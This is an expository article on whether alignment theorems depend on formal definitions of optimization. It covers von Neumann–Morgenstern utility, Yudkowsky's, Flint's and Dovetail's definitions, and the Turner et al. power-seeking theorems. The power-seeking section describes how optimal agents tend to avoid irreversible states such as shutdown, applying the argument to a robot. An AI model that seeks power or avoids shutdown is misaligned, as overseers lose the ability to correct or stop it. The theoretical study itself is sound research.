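# Which alignment theorems depend on a formal notion of optimization or goal-directedness

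## What does it mean for a theorem to depend on a notion of optimization?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of the field is experimental or informal, but some of its best-known arguments rely on theorems. People cite them to support the claims that capable agents tend to seek power, that only a system that maximizes expected utility is safe from exploitation, and that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them.

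Words such as "agent", "optimizer" and "goal-directed" appear throughout these arguments, but the proofs may not use them. A proof may need only a symmetry, or a limit on how badly a system performs, and then the theorem also covers systems that nobody would describe as pursuing anything. This matters in practice because an engineer can try to check whether a system stays within such a limit, while *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

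### A small decision problem

At closing time, a warehouse robot in a hall can either roll into a charging dock and stay there or enter a corridor that ends at a door. The door jams on half of all nights, leaving the robot in the corridor until morning. If the door opens, the robot can restock shelf A or shelf B. The owner scores each night by how it ends: 5 points for shelf A, 2 for the dock, 1 for shelf B and 0 for the corridor.

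A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation it can face. The owner's scores are a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state (or to each state and action) and is used to score policies. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy outscores on that reward function. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the best attainable score and its own.

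| Policy | Average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the corridor, then restock A | 2.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between the dock and the policy above | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Go to the dock | 2 | 0.5 |
| Enter the corridor, then restock B | 0.5 | 2 |

The optimal policy is to try for shelf A. If the door jammed on more than 60 per cent of nights, the dock would be better.

None of this describes the inside of the robot. One model might carry a computer that compares 2.5 with 2 and picks the larger number. Another might run on a rail that leads through the door to shelf A. Both have the same policy and zero regret. If the owner decides that a night in the dock is worth 6 points, both robots stop being optimal, though no part of them has changed. Optimality is a relation between a policy, an environment and a list of numbers, and it requires much less than most people have in mind when they call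 something an optimizer.

A *utility function* also assigns numbers, but to outcomes, and the expected value of those numbers ranks a system's options. On a single night, the owner's scores could serve as either function. But the reward function records how someone scores the robot, whereas a utility function attributed to the robot summarizes what the robot itself prefers, and these can differ. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions with a reward function. Levine (2026) warns in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, that the trained system often does not seek that reward, especially in an environment unlike the one it trained in.

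### Where a goal can enter a theorem

A theorem can include optimization as a hypothesis about the system, such as "the agent follows an optimal policy" or "its regret is at most δ". The theorem then applies only to systems that satisfy the hypothesis. Some of these hypotheses are stronger than others. For example, requiring zero regret is stronger than requiring small regret. Requiring the system to search through plans is a different kind of hypothesis, because a system can search and still choose badly, and the robot on the rail does well without searching.

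A goal can also enter as an input, when a theorem takes a reward or utility function as given and its conclusion concerns that function. One of Levine's examples, a theorem of Richens and Everitt, has both an input and a hypothesis. The input is a known utility function, and the hypothesis is that the agent keeps its regret on that function small across a family of changes to the environment. An observer can then work out a causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. The warehouse shows why the input matters. Suppose the robot chooses well by its own estimates and heads for the dock. An observer who knows that the scores are 5, 2, 1 and 0 can infer that the robot puts the chance of a jam at 60 per cent or more. Without the scores, the observer can infer very little, because a robot that valued the dock highly would go there even if it expected the door to open. Levine's general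 point is that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal.

Finally, a goal can appear in the conclusion. The classical case is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which starts from preferences between lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. It assumes four things:

- any two lotteries are comparable (completeness);
- the preferences contain no cycles (transitivity);
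- small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference (continuity);
- mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged (independence).

These axioms imply that there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the preferences do. The utility function is a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption. It is unique up to a change of scale and zero point. Suppose the robot is indifferent between a certain night in the dock and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of restocking shelf A and a 60 per cent chance of a night in the corridor. If the corridor has utility 0 and restocking shelf A has utility 1, the dock must have utility 0.4.

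These cases should be kept apart because an objection to one may not apply to another. The objection that a system has no goals is serious for a theorem that assumes goals, but irrelevant to one that only takes a list of scores supplied by the owner. It doesn't count against the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem until the objector says which of the four axioms the system violates.

### The test

A theorem depends on a notion if replacing that notion with a weaker condition can make the conclusion false or impossible to state. Checking this takes four steps.

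1. List the hypotheses, including those about the environment.
2. Replace the notion of optimization with something weaker and see whether the proof survives.
3. Look for a system that satisfies the hypotheses but that nobody would call an optimizer.
4. Check whether the conclusion itself mentions the notion.

Almost any theorem fails when a hypothesis is deleted, so deleting the optimization hypothesis is a poor test of whether the theorem depends on it. A better test is to replace it with a weaker condition that non-optimizers also meet. If the conclusion still follows, the theorem does not depend on optimization. Showing dependence requires a counterexample, a system that meets the weaker condition but violates the conclusion.

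Mathematicians have long worked this way. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), a classroom dialogue about how mathematics grows, cites advice from a 1927 textbook by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. The textbook tells readers to check whether a proof uses every assumption, to try to get the same result from fewer, and to continue until counterexamples show that no more can be dropped.

The third step relies on judgement about what people would call an optimizer, so it works best with blatant cases. It can also support a hypothesis by showing that the hypothesis excludes a trivial system. For example, the conditions of Richens and Everitt exclude a thermostat without defining a goal. A thermostat might seem to qualify because it keeps a room warm, so its regret is small when it controls a heater. But Levine points out that if someone wires its output to an air conditioner, it keeps the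 air conditioner running as the room gets colder, and its regret is then large.

A toy theorem illustrates the whole test. Suppose a system moves from state to state, and we can assign each state a non-negative whole number so that every step strictly lowers the number. Then the system must stop. If the number starts at *n*, then after *k* steps it is at most *n* − *k*. It cannot fall below zero, so *k* cannot exceed *n*.

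Alan Turing proposed this argument in 1949 as a way to prove that computer programs halt. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor is a simple case. It replaces a pair of whole numbers with the smaller one and the remainder after division, so 48 and 18 become 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. The second number falls every time and cannot go below 0, so the method has to end.

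Suppose someone adds the hypothesis that the system is *trying* to lower the number. The proof doesn't use this hypothesis. An hourglass meets the other conditions, with the number of grains in the upper bulb as the falling number, and nobody thinks an hourglass is trying to do anything. Trying also can't replace the condition that the number falls. A sailor bailing out a boat that leaks as fast as he bails is trying to lower the water, but the level stays the same and he may go on bailing all night.

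The theorem does need its other hypotheses. If the number can stay the same on some steps, a system can idle forever. If fractions are allowed, the number can run through 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on without end. If negative numbers are allowed, it can keep falling past zero forever. The requirement that the number fall at every step can be weakened, though. If the number never rises, and it falls at least once in every hundred steps, the system stops before step 100(*n* + 1).

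The toy theorem shows only that the system stops. The number may not have reached zero; an hourglass, for example, can clog. Proving that the system reaches its target requires specifying the target, which makes a goal one of the theorem's inputs. It also requires assuming that the system never halts while the number is above zero. These two additions are enough to prove the stronger result, and the proof still doesn't assume that the system is trying to reach the target.

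### Two complications

The test could look empty, because no theorem needs a defined term if the definition meets two traditional requirements. An explicit definition equates a new term with an expression in terms already available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions, every statement that contains the new term must have an equivalent without it, and introducing the term must not make any statement that lacks it newly provable. For example, if a system is called a "descender" when every step strictly lowers its number, then "Every descender stops" is just a shorter statement of the toy theorem.

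By that standard every formal definition of optimization is dispensable, so a more useful test is whether the theorem needs the condition that the word stands for. The theorem still holds without the word "descender", but it fails without the strict fall. The first step is therefore to unpack whatever a paper calls an agent or an optimizer. If "optimizer" means "system with zero regret on this reward function", the theorem is about zero regret, and it covers the robot on the rail. If the word appears only in the title and the commentary, with no formal condition attached, the proof cannot be using it.

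The other complication is that showing a theorem doesn't need its notion of optimization broadens the theorem rather than refuting it, because the hypothesis becomes weaker. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition that even a uniformly random chooser can meet, so its result covers more decision-makers than its predecessor's did. Critics can then no longer object that a given AI system falls outside the theorem because it is not really an optimizer. But the finding can also weaken the case of the theorem's advocates, since a conclusion that holds for hourglasses or random choosers can hardly be a discovery about agency in particular.

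Lakatos's main example shows what else there is to gain. For a cube, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed that the same sum gives 2 for many other solids, and mathematicians conjectured that it does so for all of them. But if you put a small cube in the middle of the top face of a larger one, the sum is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The formula is safe if restricted to convex solids, those without dents or holes, but the standard proof, due to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, never uses convexity. It removes one face, stretches the remaining surface flat, cuts the faces into triangles along diagonals, and takes the triangles away one by one. The proof requires that the surface without one face can lie flat and that every diagonal cuts its face in two. An L-shaped block has a dent but satisfies both conditions, and its sum is 12 − 18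 + 8 = 2. The stacked cubes fail the second condition because the top of the larger one is a ring, and a single cut across a ring leaves it in one piece.

Lakatos named the solids that meet the first condition "simple", and he called concepts that arise in this way proof-generated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he held that mathematical concepts start out vague or ambiguous and become precise as people refine proofs and concepts together. *Proofs and Refutations*, the book that grew out of the dialogue, adds examples from mathematical analysis, including uniform convergence and bounded variation.

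Goal-directedness is still a vague concept. One way to make it precise is to collect intuitive cases, such as chess engines, thermostats and people, and look for a definition that classifies them correctly. Another is to start from the arguments that use the word and identify what they assume about the system. With informal arguments, the second approach tends to be circular, because the argument assumes a system that does whatever furthers its goal, which is roughly what "goal-directed" meant in the first place. A theorem is easier to examine because its proof is written out, so we can see every step that uses a condition. This makes explicit which conditions the proof requires, even if goal-directedness turns out not to be one of them. If the proof does require a notion of goal-directedness, that notion is a candidate for the definition.

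The candidates are the theorems on power-seeking, the money-pump and coherence theorems about exploitable preferences, the good regulator theorem, the theorems on the world models of capable agents, the bounds that include a measured amount of optimization, and a smaller group of results whose statements explicitly mention agents or goals. Several use terms from existing formal definitions of optimization, which differ on what counts as an optimizer.

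## How has optimization been defined formally?

Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, states in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, although people tend to feel they know one when they see it. The main proposals define different kinds of things. Eliezer Yudkowsky's defines a score for an outcome, Alex Flint's defines a property of a whole physical system, and Dovetail's defines a property of a path through a set of states.

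None of these proposals requires a system to search or plan, but the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* does. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. By that definition, the warehouse robot that compares 2.5 with 2 is an optimizer and its twin on the rail is not, though both follow the same policy. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair, who works on the same approach as Dovetail, sets this definition aside as too restrictive about the mechanism.

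### Yudkowsky's measure

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the space of outcomes. If the space is finite, the measure can be a simple count. The optimization power of an outcome *x* is

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as preferred as *x*),

where P gives the probabilities that would hold if no optimization were taking place. Each halving of the chance adds one bit.

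Suppose a panel has ten two-way switches, and all 1,024 settings are equally likely by default. Someone wants the first eight switches up and doesn't care about the last two. We later find the first eight up and the last two down. Four settings are at least as good as this one, so the chance of doing as well by default is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the outcome scores 8 bits.

The panel is in the same position in every row of the next table. Only the baseline and the preferences change.

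| Default chances | Preference | Chance of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings equally likely | First eight up, last two irrelevant | 4/1,024 | 8 |
| All settings equally likely | The more switches up, the better | 56/1,024 | 4.2 |
| All settings equally likely | The fewer switches up, the better | 1,013/1,024 | 0.02 |
| All settings equally likely | Exactly this setting | 1/1,024 | 10 |
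| Each switch up with chance 3/4 | First eight up, last two irrelevant | about 1/10 | 3.3 |

The statement that something "exerted 8 bits of optimization" is therefore incomplete without an ordering and a baseline. A theorem that uses the measure has to specify both in its hypotheses.

The score is also assigned to the outcome, so lucky results count. If a child flips switches at random and happens to leave the first eight up, the result still scores 8 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead scores an action by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes. Random flipping has a 1 in 256 chance of scoring 8 bits and otherwise scores 0, so its average is about 0.03 bits.

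The baseline is the hardest input to justify. A commenter on that post noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a high score may reflect the surroundings more than the person who wanted the taco. The commenter added that working out the right default probabilities amounts to working out which tasks are hard, which was most of what people wanted from the measure. Another commenter objected that nothing would surprise an observer who knew everything, so for that observer nothing would be an optimizer. The usual reply is that P represents what the observer would believe if no optimizer were present, rather than what the observer actually believes.

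Yudkowsky also treats the number as evidence of an optimizer, because a highly improbable good outcome suggests that one produced it. This is only roughly right. A reader of his post pointed out that if every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by default.

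Because the measure uses only an ordering, it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks at two ways of bringing in a utility function, and both run into trouble:

- One replaces the probability in the formula with a share of expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0, reaching the best one scores 0.93 bits. Add a fourth outcome that is terrible but has no chance of occurring, and the score rises to almost 1.6 bits, though nothing that can happen has changed.
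- The other, due to John Wentworth, converts a utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximizing expected utility becomes the same as minimizing a quantity measured in bits. But one extra bit is then just one extra unit of utility. Doubling all the utilities doubles the bits, and since a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no fixed scale, the doubled version represents the same preferences.

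### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint drops both the preferences and the baseline. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an optimizing system as one that meets these conditions:

- there is a set of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, from any of which the system tends to evolve towards a *target set*;
- the target set is small relative to the basin;
- the system keeps tending towards the same target set despite perturbations.

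His opening example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* = 1 and adjusts it to minimize (*x*² − 2)², which is zero at the square root of two. At each step it computes the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from the guess. At *x* = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the next steps correct it, and the program still ends at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

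The basin is smaller than Flint says, since it doesn't include every number that the computer can store. With his step size, the program gets to the square root of two from positive guesses below about 15.9. A guess of 0 stays at 0 because the slope there is zero, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 100 overshoots so far that the numbers grow without limit. The program is still an optimizing system, since Flint expects every basin to have an edge, but anyone using the definition in a proof has to establish where the edge is.

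A ball in a valley also qualifies as an optimizing system. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target is the bottom. The ball will still end up there if someone moves or pushes it, but not if they reshape it into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system what Flint calls more *robust*, meaning that it withstands more kinds of disturbance. For example, if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint considers the difference between the two systems one of degree.

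Flint describes two further dimensions along which optimizing systems vary. *Duality* is the extent to which we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it optimizes. The robot and the ball separate easily. A tree doesn't: it grows towards full size and recovers from lost branches, but no part of it is the optimizer and no part the thing optimized. *Retargetability* is the possibility of giving the system a different target set by a microscopic change. Flipping a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No microscopic change to the valley would do that to the ball alone. (The theorems on power-seeking use "retargetability" for a more exact property, which concerns permutations.)

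The definition does not include duality or retargetability, and its clause about perturbations is redundant because it follows from the clause about the basin, as a reviewer pointed out in a review published with the essay on the forum LessWrong. If every configuration in the basin leads to the target set, so does any configuration within the basin that a disturbance produces. Without the redundant clause, the definition describes an *attractor*, a standard object in the theory of dynamical systems, which studies how states change over time under a fixed rule. Flint acknowledges the close connection. A proof about his optimizing systems is thus a proof about attractors, unless it also specifies which disturbances must leave the system inside the basin.

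His definition and Yudkowsky's measure can conflict in both directions. The child's lucky switch setting scores 8 bits, but the child and the panel are not an optimizing system, because another round of flipping would end in a different setting. The ball in the valley is an optimizing system, but it scores almost nothing if the baseline already accounts for gravity and the shape of the ground, because the ball is then expected to end up at the bottom.

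### Moving up an ordering

Dovetail's *Optimization* requires less than either definition. It defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory is going up a given ordering of its states. *Order-theoretic optimization* describes the two orderings involved, time and a ranking of the states. In the ranking, any two states must be comparable, and if *b* ranks above *a* and *c* above *b*, then *c* ranks above *a*. Altair also allows ties. The ranking need not be anyone's preference, and the system need not contain an optimizer. If states with smaller numbers rank higher, systems that lower a whole number at every step, such as the hourglass, are optimizing systems in this sense, so the toy theorem about them is a theorem about optimization.

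We can use an ordering to determine whether a system is optimizing, but not how strongly. To measure strength, Altair adds a probability distribution over states and recovers Yudkowsky's formula, which Altair calls the *absolute optimization* of a state. The difference between two states' absolute optimization is their *relative optimization*. Suppose more heads are better in three coin tosses. Three heads have a probability of 1/8 and score 3 bits. A single head scores 0.19 bits, because the probability of at least one head is 7/8. The relative optimization from one head to three is therefore 2.81 bits. Unlike Yudkowsky, Dovetail reserves the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

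Mateusz Bagiński argues in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) that an ordering of states is, by itself, of limited use for defining optimization. Even "going up" the ordering is ambiguous. If no step may make things worse, the definition excludes a system that accepts a small loss now for a large gain later. If only the final state matters, somebody has to decide when the process ends.

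When outcomes are uncertain, an ordering of states does not always determine which of two systems optimizes more. Suppose one system reaches the best of four states half the time and the third best half the time, while another reaches the second best 99 per cent of the time and the worst 1 per cent of the time. The ordering alone does not determine which optimizes more. Converting ranks into bits does, but the result depends on the baseline. If all four states are equally likely by default, the first system averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the default chances from best to worst are 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the first averages 1.71 and the second 1.98. Bagiński concludes that measuring optimization under uncertainty brings back something equivalent to maximizing a reward, so the ordering alone may not be of much use. Altair accepts that choosing between gambles requires numbers, but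 regards such choices as a feature of agents rather than of optimization in general.

### Shrinking the range of possibilities

Dovetail also describes optimization as something that "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space". One way to make this exact is to use entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about a system's state. If all 1,024 settings of the panel are equally likely, its entropy is 10 bits. If someone then always puts the first eight switches up and leaves the last two alone, four equally likely settings remain, and the entropy is 2 bits. The reduction is 8 bits, the same as the score in the first row of the table. But a vandal who always puts the first eight switches down also achieves 8 bits, because entropy reduction measures how much the range of settings narrows, regardless of whether anyone wanted the settings that remain.

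Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, examines what physics allows here. The microscopic laws are reversible, so distinct starting states of the universe must lead to distinct final states, and an isolated system cannot funnel many states into a few. Only a part of it can do that. Daniel C distinguishes three ways for an agent to narrow the state of one part:

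- it can release the entropy into the surroundings as waste heat;
- it can move the entropy into its own memory, as when it records the positions of ten randomly set switches and resets them, so that the memory holds the 10 bits that the panel has lost;
- it can use information that it already has. If the memory already matches the panel, memory and panel together have 10 bits of entropy, not 20. Resetting the panel leaves those 10 bits in the memory, so the total does not change.

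This approach still relies on an observer's probabilities, and Daniel C finds it odd that an agent's physical capacity to do work should depend on an observer's beliefs. The proposed remedy is *algorithmic entropy*, which in simple cases is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the state. A long panel with every switch up has a short description, but a random setting usually doesn't. The length depends on which computer runs the program, but Daniel C cites arguments that it differs little between realistic computers.

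### Hard cases

The oldest difficulty is that any process can look like an optimizer after the fact. In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), Altair notes that if every ordering is allowed, we can claim that any trajectory was strongly optimizing for whatever state came last. The fourth row of the table is an example of such an ordering, and it has the highest score.

Yudkowsky's answer is to subtract the bits needed to describe the goal from the bits of surprise it explains. Suppose a coin lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 tosses. The hypothesis that a mind wanted that sequence explains 30 bits of surprise, but describing the sequence also takes about 30 bits, so the hypothesis gains nothing. "All heads" takes far fewer bits to describe. He adds that even a coin that always lands heads doesn't need a mind to explain it, because "it always lands heads" is at least as short as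 "a mind wants it to land heads". *Draft: Inferring minimizers* (Altair, 2023) similarly uses the length of the shortest program to infer whether optimization is present, though Altair describes the argument as so far only an analogy.

In a theorem, the order of the quantifiers determines whether the claim that a system optimizes is trivial. Any path that never returns to an earlier state climbs some ordering, since we can rank the states by when the system visits them. If the ordering is fixed beforehand, the same path may fail to climb it. Flint's definition avoids the problem in another way, by requiring many starting points to lead to the same small target. Billiard balls don't meet this requirement, because nudging one while they are moving changes where they come to rest.

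Dovetail counts simple attractors, such as the ball in the valley, as optimization, even though they seem too dull to be paradigms of it. It expects agents to form the more interesting subclass. This makes the category very broad. For example, Bagiński notes that two gases mixing in a container climb an ordering that ranks states by entropy. The LessWrong review of Flint's essay objects that reasoning about the dangers of optimization in general then has to include pandemics and runaway global warming. The review also says that Flint's definition omits learning, which lets an agent steer many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

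Yudkowsky instead describes optimization as a viewpoint we adopt when a process is easier to predict from its target than from its steps, in the LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026. For example, we can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win without being able to predict its next move. By contrast, we can predict where a ball on a complicated mountain will get stuck by following the local slope, but assuming that it is heading for the foot of the mountain gives the wrong answer. The entry also describes optimization processes as searching for actions and plans, which is close to the requirement Altair rejected.

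In Daniel Filan's 2018 bottle cap example, the water in an uncapped bottle could end up almost anywhere, while a cap keeps it in a tiny region. Yet hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer. The cap is hard to exclude under definitions based on shrinking the set of reachable states, and under Yudkowsky's measure if the uncapped bottle is the baseline. If each of 100 molecules would independently be outside the uncapped bottle half the time, finding them all inside scores 100 bits relative to a preference for that outcome. The order-theoretic definition excludes a capped bottle that sits still, because its state is not moving up the ordering.

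Flint excludes it because the target set, in which all the water is inside, is no smaller than the basin. A molecule placed outside shows no tendency to return. The exclusion depends on the requirement that the target set be small relative to the basin, not on the clause about perturbations.

A further problem is that a typical trajectory in an ergodic system eventually spreads over the whole space of states, so it cannot remain in a small target set for ever. Dovetail infers that optimization can be temporary. Flint similarly notes that machines and organisms all decay once their power runs out, and suggests either assuming an external source of power or requiring the system to tend toward its target set only up to some fixed time.

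### Why look for a definition, and what has come of it

Dovetail believes powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can strongly optimize their surroundings. In *Order-theoretic optimization*, it hopes to prove broadly applicable theorems and then apply them to specific AI systems. It works this generally because a theorem with fewer premises depends on fewer assumptions about the real world. But such theorems would also cover hourglasses and mixing gases, so a theorem about dangerous agents will need further conditions, and its conclusions may depend mostly on those conditions.

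So far the definitions have produced few theorems. The results in Altair's 2023 draft are elementary consequences of the formula, for example that staying in the same state counts as zero optimization and moving up the ordering counts as positive. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar gave exact definitions of robustness and retargetability for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. They applied these definitions to a few examples, but in the abstract they only speculate about how the two properties are related.

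The recent attempts also lack a theorem that depends on a definition of optimization. Yudkowsky's 2026 wiki entry contains no theorem, and it warns that people often cannot apply the mathematics directly. Daniel C's post proves a version of the second law of thermodynamics. It groups microscopic states into larger cells, assumes that the chance of moving to each cell depends only on the present one, and derives that entropy production is never negative on average. The three kinds of optimization come after the proof, as ways for an agent to respect that limit. The proof uses only the probabilities of moving between cells, so it applies equally to systems that are not agents, such as a cooling cup of coffee.

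## Do the power-seeking theorems need an agent that optimizes?

Money, freedom of movement and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued from this that intelligent machines would tend to pursue such things whatever their final goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned a version of the argument into a theorem, which reached its published form in 2021. The theorem concerns optimal policies, so it seems to depend on optimization in the strictest sense. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli proved a more general theorem that doesn't assume optimality. Most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model, according to Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

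### The theorem about optimal policies

The setting is a *Markov decision process*. It has finitely many states and actions, and the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward *t* steps away is worth γ^*t* of its face value. The *optimal value* V*_R*(*s*, γ) is the highest total of discounted rewards that any policy can expect if it starts in state *s* and the reward function is *R*. The POWER of a state (the capitals distinguish it from the everyday word) is

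POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over *R* of [V*_R*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average runs over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent receives it whatever it does. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 on every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor brings this back to 1.

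Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A warehouse robot that can never leave its dock has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the robot is in a corridor and must move on to shelf A or shelf B and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With *n* shelves, its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1).

These figures depend on the distribution. If every reward function in it favoured the dock, the dock would have the most POWER. For a more general result, Turner and colleagues compare sets of options. An option is the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. Suppose the warehouse door always works. Going to the dock leaves one option, spending all the time there. Entering the corridor leaves two, spending all the time at shelf A or all the time at shelf B. One set *contains a copy* of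 a second set if swapping some pairs of states turns the second into a subset of the first. Swapping the dock with shelf A turns {dock} into {shelf A}, so the corridor's set contains a copy of the dock's. The dock's set cannot contain a copy of the corridor's, because it has only one option and the corridor's has two.

The main theorem has three hypotheses:

- the agent follows a policy that maximizes its average reward in the long run;
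- one set of options contains a copy of another;
- any other option that could be uniquely best for some reward function has no states in common with the options in these two sets.

Its conclusion is about permutations of a reward function, which assign the same numbers to different states. A permutation favours a set if it makes an option in that set optimal and no option in the other. For every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Companion results show that, for most permutations of any distribution, a state with a larger set of options also has at least as much POWER as the other state.

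The proof swaps the rewards of two places. If a reward function makes the dock the best place to be, exchanging the dock's reward with shelf A's makes shelf A the best place. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so each permutation that favours the dock has its own partner that favours the corridor. For example, if the rewards are 5, 2 and 1, the dock gets the 5 in two of the six permutations, and a shelf gets it in the other four.

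Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man with the usual score removed. If the player goes left, a ghost kills them and the game stays on a "game over" screen forever. Going another way leads to thousands of other long-run options. Most permutations of any reward function therefore make it optimal not to go left. The same reasoning applies to a robot if shutdown is a state it cannot leave.

The theorem does need its symmetry condition. In the original warehouse, the door jams on half of all nights, so entering the corridor leads to an even lottery between corridor and shelf. No swap of states can turn a certain night in the dock into a lottery, so the theorem does not apply. There are 24 ways to assign the owner's scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0 to the four end states, and entering the corridor is better in 18 of them. But if the scores are 10, 9, 7 and 0, the dock is better in 14 of the 24. These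 are the cases where the dock is worth 10 or 9, or where it is worth 7 and a night in the corridor is worth 0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make the condition hard to satisfy.

### What "most" counts

Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote in which every permutation has one ballot, so a permutation that no designer would write down counts as much as a sensible one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that even the generalized theorem of 2022 describes tendencies across permuted objectives rather than facts about any fixed agent. For example, a robot whose owner has given the dock the highest score goes to the dock, even if most permutations of its objective would send it elsewhere.

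The count becomes a probability if the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution. Permuting the states then leaves the joint distribution of rewards unchanged, so the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as the smaller. But designers do not draw rewards at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to write good reward functions, and add that it may still be hard to specify the permutations that avoid harmful power-seeking.

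Like other majority votes, this one can produce a cycle. Suppose a parameter has three settings, which permutations exchange, and options A, B and C score (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) under them. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each under two of the three settings. So when one option beats a second and the second beats a third, we cannot always conclude that the first beats the third.

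### The theorem without optimal policies

Turner and Tadepalli start from a decision rule with an adjustable setting θ, which can be a utility function or any other object that permutations can rearrange. Let *f*(A | θ) and *f*(B | θ) be the chances that the rule produces an outcome in set A or in set B. The *orbit* of θ is the set of all its permutations. The rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation, applied to any θ for which *f*(A | θ) is greater than *f*(B | θ), makes an outcome in B more likely than one in A.

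The full theorem uses a stronger version. A rule is *n*-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are *n* permutations with these properties:

1. Each of them turns any setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The resulting settings are all allowed.
3. Two different permutations from the list never produce the same setting, even if they start from different settings that favour A.

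The conclusion is that in every orbit, at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A.

The proof is by counting. Suppose *m* settings in an orbit favour A. By the first two properties, each permutation on the list sends all *m* of them to allowed settings that favour B. A permutation never merges two settings into one, so it produces *m* different settings. By the third property, different permutations produce no settings in common. With *n* permutations on the list, the orbit therefore contains at least *nm* settings that favour B.

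The proof does not use reward, value or maximization, and it does not even require *f* to be a probability. Turner and Tadepalli write that "orbit-level incentives do not require optimality".

### Pac-Man with three outcomes

Their main illustration has three final outcomes. Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Set A contains only the ghost, and set B contains the two fruits. The utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so the orbit has six members. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man ends with a fruit under four decision rules:

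- a *maximizer* picks the outcome with the highest utility;
- a *minimizer* picks the one with the lowest;
- a *Boltzmann chooser* picks each outcome with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility;
- a *satisficer* picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
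|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.99995 | 1 |

The maximizer, the minimizer and the Boltzmann chooser all favour the fruits in four permutations and the ghost in two. The minimizer does so even though it picks the option with the lowest utility.

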